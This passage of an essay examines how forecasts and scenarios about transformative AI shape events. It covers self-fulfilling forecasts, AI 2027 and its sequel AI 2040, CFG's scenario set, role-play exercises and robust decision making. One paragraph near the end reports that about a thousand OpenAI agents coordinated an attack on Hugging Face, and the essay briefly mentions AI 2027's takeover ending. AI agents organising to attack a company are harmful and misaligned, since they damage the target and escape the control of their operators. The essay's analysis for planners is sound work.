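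*f* = *R*(*f*)

Suppose that companies take more precautions when *f*, the published forecast of the probability of a serious AI accident next year, is higher, so that the actual probability is *R*(*f*) = 0.6 − 0.4*f*.

| Published forecast | Probability after publication |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 36% | 46% |
| 43% | 43% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 100% | 20% |

Solving *f* = 0.6 − 0.4*f* gives *f* = 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.43. A forecaster who publishes 43% will be right, even though publishing the forecast changes the probability.

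Such a forecast always exists if *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the resulting probability jump. The resulting probability can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so if it never jumps, it must equal the forecast somewhere from 0% to 100%.

The forecaster can find this point before publishing anything, without publishing 60%, then 36%, then 46%, and closing in on 43%. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, Grunberg and Modigliani called it a misunderstanding to think that trial and error is necessary. It can also fail when a correct forecast exists. If *R*(*f*) were 1 − *f*, the corrections would alternate between 60% and 40% forever, but a forecast of 50% would still be correct.

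The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. To calculate it, forecasters have to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that forecasters may therefore never learn the right number. The guarantee also has limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg himself later wrote, in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), that a correct forecast exists in most cases.

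A sudden jump in people's reactions to a forecast can also make it impossible to publish an accurate one. Suppose a government will impose emergency safety rules if the published probability of an accident is 50% or more. The probability is 70% without the rules and 20% with them. Any published forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or above is too high.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can get around such jumps by choosing at random between forecasts. In this example, they could publish 49% in about 59% of cases and 50% in the rest. The average forecast and the share of cases with an accident would then both be about 49%, so the forecasts would pass a check that treats 49% and 50% as practically the same. But this works only over many similar cases, and transformative AI will probably arrive only once.

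Perdomo also warns that matching the outcome is too modest a goal. Suppose bank customers panic exactly as much as a forecaster tells them to expect, so that *R*(*f*) = *f*. Every forecast is then correct, but a forecast of 50% leaves the bank's fate uncertain, while a forecast of 0% saves the bank.

Forecasters who want a good score may even have a reason to mislead people. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) considers a case in which the true probability drifts towards the published one:

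*R*(*f*) = *αf* + (1 − *α*)*p*

Here *p* is the probability without a forecast and *α* is the strength of the drift. If *p* is 30% and *α* is 0.5, an honest forecast of 30% leaves the probability unchanged and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A forecast of 0% lowers the probability to 15% and has a better expected score, 0.15. The forecaster gains by publishing a false number because that forecast makes the event easier to predict.

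### Why stories are harder to adjust

A forecaster can change a probability from 60% to 43% to account for how people will react to the forecast, but most events in a story either happen or don't. Suppose only two AI companies have a model worth stealing, and in a published scenario, spies steal the first company's model. That company hires more guards, so the spies go to the second. If the scenario had named the second company, that company would have hired the guards and the spies would have gone to the first. Neither version can come true, and no intermediate version could either.

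A forecaster could avoid the problem by giving each company a 50% chance of being robbed, but that replaces the story with a probability. A story can still come true after it is published if nobody in it would want to act differently after reading it. For example, a chip company that read that all its rivals would keep up with Moore's law had a good reason to keep up too. Gloor's check is to ask who would act differently if a prediction came true. A scenario writer can extend it by also asking who would act differently after reading the prediction.

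Reflexivity also makes old forecasts harder to grade. Palacio-Vera notes that people acting on a theory's predictions may make a false theory look right or a sound one look wrong. If *AI 2027* led a government to prevent the takeover in its darker ending, the scenario would be less accurate but much more useful. Forecasters could make grading easier by stating what they expect to happen if nobody responds to the forecast, or by sealing a private forecast and opening it later.

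### What AI 2027 changed

Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were aiming for accuracy in *AI 2027* and that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation." They also hoped to start a broad conversation and offered prizes for rival scenarios. That conversation soon reached Vice President Vance, who had read the story. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in an interview about pausing AI development, Vance answered that he did not know, because China might not pause and Americans might then end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

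*se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique, cites this answer as evidence that the story failed. It argues that most readers who are not already worried about AI safety take *AI 2027* as a story about an arms race, so the story may encourage the race it warns about. Others replied that Vance had at least treated a pause as a possible choice, and that American officials had seen China as a technological rival for years before *AI 2027*. Both sides read a lot into one hesitant answer. The answer shows that the story influenced what the vice president was prepared to discuss, but it gives no sign that policy changed.

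The exact date in the title later became a liability. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry and felt misled when Kokotajlo moved his forecast later. The complaint is only partly fair, since the team's medians were later than 2027 from the start. But how people react to a forecast depends on how much they believe it, and readers who remember only a date will trust the next warning less if that date moves.

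The sequel, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In the announcement, also called *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) described the story as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios reported that they thought people could slow superintelligence but not prevent it. In September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

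The group has therefore moved openly from forecasting to trying to influence events. This is more honest than presenting a recommendation as a neutral forecast, but readers now have to judge whether a plan is good as well as whether it could happen. A forecast of rapid progress is now also part of the group's case for delay.

### Withheld evidence and an expected threshold

People may also withhold evidence from public forecasts because they worry that publishing it could change what happens. When METR published its November 2026 estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, it reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers speed up.

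The reason is plausible. If the evidence showed which uses of AI had helped Anthropic's researchers most, rivals could copy them, and publishing it would speed up AI research further. The physicist Leo Szilard had a similar worry in the 1930s, when he tried to keep his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret. But keeping useful methods from competitors is also good for business, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. The public has to rely on METR's summary of evidence that other forecasters can't examine.

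Under Anthropic's safety policy, a forecast can also trigger action. The company can meet the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress either by observing such progress or by expecting it. In an amended filing for its planned share sale, dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

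Acting on an expectation gives a company time to prepare, which matters if the acceleration could be well under way before anyone had measured it. But outsiders can't check an expectation as they could a measurement, so a company that wanted to avoid extra precautions could forecast slower progress. Anthropic instead forecast rapid progress, which counts in its favour, although that forecast may also appeal to potential investors.

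### From nuclear war to oil prices

Planners use scenarios to avoid relying on any one forecast. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, helped develop the method to plan for nuclear war. No two nuclear powers had ever fought each other, so planners had no past cases to study. Kahn borrowed the word "scenario" from film-making and wrote out how a crisis might unfold step by step. Readers then had to decide what they would do at each point, instead of treating nuclear war as a single event too terrible to think about.

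Pierre Wack adapted scenarios for business at the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s his team described futures in which oil became scarce and expensive. Wack later wrote that the first set had little effect because it only described uncertainties managers already knew about. The next set separated what was still uncertain from what recent events had made nearly certain. Demand for oil was rising quickly, and some exporting countries earned more than they could spend, so they had little reason to keep increasing production. The team then showed managers how many unlikely things would have to happen for oil to stay cheap. The price rose about fourfold in the crisis of 1973–74.

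Wack's team was partly forecasting when it told managers that cheap oil was unlikely to last. In his account, the scenarios were useful because they changed what managers took for granted.

### Five AI scenarios with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question was whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast. Another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, would sign a binding agreement to limit AI development.

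Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty experts, none from industry, criticised the drafts, and CFG changed some of the results in response. For instance, it had assumed that an AI arms race would end in war, but it added an ending in which the rival powers settle into a long standoff.

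CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data, and AI remains useful but limited. In one ending, a calm period follows in which AI tools are cheap and widely available. In the other, criminals use freely available models for a wave of cyberattacks. The remaining scenarios cover dominance by a few companies, international diplomacy, an arms race and a takeoff.

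CFG decided not to give probabilities, so that policymakers would take each future seriously. But it still judged probability when it discarded combinations as implausible. For example, it ruled out an escalating rivalry between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise treat AI as urgent enough. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. Yet governments have raced with less at stake, and the American and Chinese dispute over AI chips began in 2022, when AI could automate very little research. CFG also forecasts in its main conclusions that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely".

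Another rule shows how easily a filter can remove more than its designers intended. CFG discarded futures with no international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else but the leading American developer doesn't have a year's lead over the leading Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the developer in front is American. But both are true if a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, so the rule removes that future too.

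CFG also chose scenarios for their relevance to policy. It left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse. It said it did this because futures with misuse were more useful to policymakers and it wanted to keep the list short, not because the omitted futures were unlikely. This is a sensible way to choose exercises, as long as nobody treats the share of scenarios that end badly as the probability of a bad outcome.

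Planning scenarios also go out of date. In "Plateau", progress has levelled off by late 2026, but actual progress had sped up by then. A planner should now drop the scenario's dates but could still prepare for a later stall.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen suggest avoiding lists that are mostly about AI itself by writing separate scenarios for society and placing each AI scenario inside several of them. They imagine, for example, that scientists had made the atomic bomb possible in the early 1930s, during the Depression and the rise of the Nazis. The same weapon would probably have had very different effects. Nobody can check such an imagined history, but it is a good reason to bring back some factors that CFG left out of its nine, such as a global recession or a public backlash. This takes more work, since ten AI endings in four kinds of society make 40 stories.

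### Role-play

In a role-playing exercise, the players supply the reactions that a single writer would have to invent. They might represent governments and AI companies with different aims, and each has to respond to what the others do. In a survey of methods, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) concludes that realistic role-playing exercises, based on data and open to a wide range of participants, have received too little attention. The survey led to a game called Intelligence Rising. The AI Futures Project drew on role-playing exercises for both of its scenarios.

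Role-play directly counters stories in which nobody responds to a coming danger, because a player whose country is about to lose a race has every reason to act. But the results depend heavily on who is playing. Avin notes that gaps in the players' knowledge can slow or derail an exercise, and that busy experts are hard to recruit. Ten games that end in conflict don't show that conflict is likely, since players have only a few hours, know that nobody will be hurt and may prefer an exciting finish. The useful results are specific moves that nobody expected, which planners can examine outside the game.

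### Choosing a policy without probabilities

A government with a list of scenarios still has to decide what to do. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for making such decisions, called robust decision making. Analysts start with a proposed policy and use a computer to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, rather than predicting the future and choosing the best policy for it. They look for the conditions under which the proposed policy fails, change it to deal with them, and test it again. They want a policy that does reasonably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best policy for any of them.

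One way to compare policies is by regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result that any available policy could have had in the same future. If *V*(*a*, *s*) is the value of policy *a* in future *s*, then

regret(*a*, *s*) = max *V*(*b*, *s*) − *V*(*a*, *s*)

where the maximum is over all the available policies *b*.

Suppose a government can wait, build capacity (by hiring experts and testing the models that companies release) or restrict AI development with strict licences and inspections. It considers three futures, in which AI progress is slow, steady or fast. The table gives an invented value out of 100 for each result, with the regret in brackets:

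| Policy | Slow | Steady | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 (0) | 60 (15) | 10 (60) | 60 |
| Build capacity | 80 (10) | 75 (0) | 50 (20) | 20 |
| Restrict | 40 (50) | 55 (20) | 70 (0) | 50 |

Building capacity has the smallest worst-case regret. It is the best policy only if progress is steady, but it is never far behind.

Now suppose there is a fourth future that nobody had listed, in which companies stop releasing their best AI and use it only themselves. The government's experts then have nothing important to test, while licences and inspections still work:

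| Policy | Value in the fourth future | Regret there | Largest regret in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Build capacity | 25 | 55 | 55 |
| Restrict | 80 | 0 | 50 |

The original figures are unchanged, but restriction now has the smallest worst-case regret. The policy that looked robust was robust only to the listed futures, so unawareness is a serious problem for this method too.

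The regret rule also gives the fourth future the same influence whether its probability is 1% or 50%. If the other three are equally likely, restriction has a better average result than building capacity only when the fourth future is more than about 20% likely. Planners therefore make an unstated judgment about probability when they decide which futures to list.

Users of robust decision making have good answers to much of this. Instead of following the regret rule mechanically, they can ask how probable the fourth future would have to be to change their choice. People who can't agree on an exact probability can often agree on whether it is above or below 20%. The planners can also improve the policy. If the government builds capacity and gives its experts the right to inspect unreleased models, the values might be 75, 70, 55 and 70. The largest regret would fall to 15, well below that of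 any original policy. But the planners could make this improvement only after somebody had thought of the fourth future.

### Triggers for changing course

A government can also adopt one policy now and decide in advance what would make it reconsider. Sarma and colleagues recommend this for AI, and suggest reconsidering if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. In either case, planners should revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios.

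Different policies should respond to different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can demonstrably do, even before its release, because a model that can help design a dangerous virus is a concern as soon as it exists. Help for workers could mostly wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but governments would have to set up the programmes beforehand. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts.

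They advise against automatic "trip wires" that would commit a government to a particular response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define beforehand, and people dispute their importance when AI crosses them. This caution is reasonable, but it weakens the proposal, because officials who only promise to think again can explain away each milestone. A middle course would be to set the date and participants of a review in advance but leave its conclusion open.

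The triggers also depend on information that governments may not have. Only the AI companies can measure directly how much of their research AI has automated, and Anthropic's redactions suggest they may be reluctant to publish it. Sarma and colleagues want companies to record it in a standard form that they could share securely with regulators. Regulators could then learn that a trigger had been met without the company revealing to competitors how it was met.

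### Whether the planning helps

There is little good evidence that scenarios improve decisions. Shell's success is the usual example, but most accounts of it come from people who took part. Companies that wrote scenarios and then did badly also have less reason to publicise them. A fair test would compare similar organisations that did and did not use scenarios, but such comparisons are rare. Tetlock found that experts' forecasts became less accurate after they worked through scenarios, though he did not test their decisions.

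Defenders reply that accuracy is the wrong standard. Avin accepts that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but argues that these methods can widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language for discussing which to aim for. Sarma and colleagues add that plans for demanding scenarios often prove useful in milder ones. A government that trained people to test whether AI can help with biological weapons could use the same people to test whether it can help with cyberattacks. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure, and the argument from Sarma and colleagues rests on experience with other kinds of planning.

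Filtering scenarios for plausibility also tends to remove strange futures, such as one in which about a thousand AI agents work together to attack a company, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. A planner who had suggested such an attack in 2024 might well have struggled to persuade a panel that it was plausible. None of CFG's nine questions is about whether AI agents might organise themselves, although one is about whether developers can make AI share their goals. Planners could keep a few of the discarded futures and test policies against them, which takes little effort when a computer does the testing.

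Preparation can also do harm. Sarma and colleagues present the argument that being unprepared for transformative AI would be far worse than preparing too early. They also present the counterargument that badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss, and that people can justify almost any expense by pointing to a possible catastrophe. They therefore favour measures that would be worth having in most futures, such as expert staff and better ways to test AI.

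Planning with triggers works only if there is time to notice a change, discuss it and respond. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their own proposals would come too late if AI advances as fast as some company leaders expect. They conclude that governments should start now, beginning with whatever they can finish quickly. If Kokotajlo's estimate of an even chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 is about right, a retraining programme that takes three years to set up has about an even chance of arriving after the change it was meant for, but an agreement that lets government experts inspect unreleased models could be ready within months.
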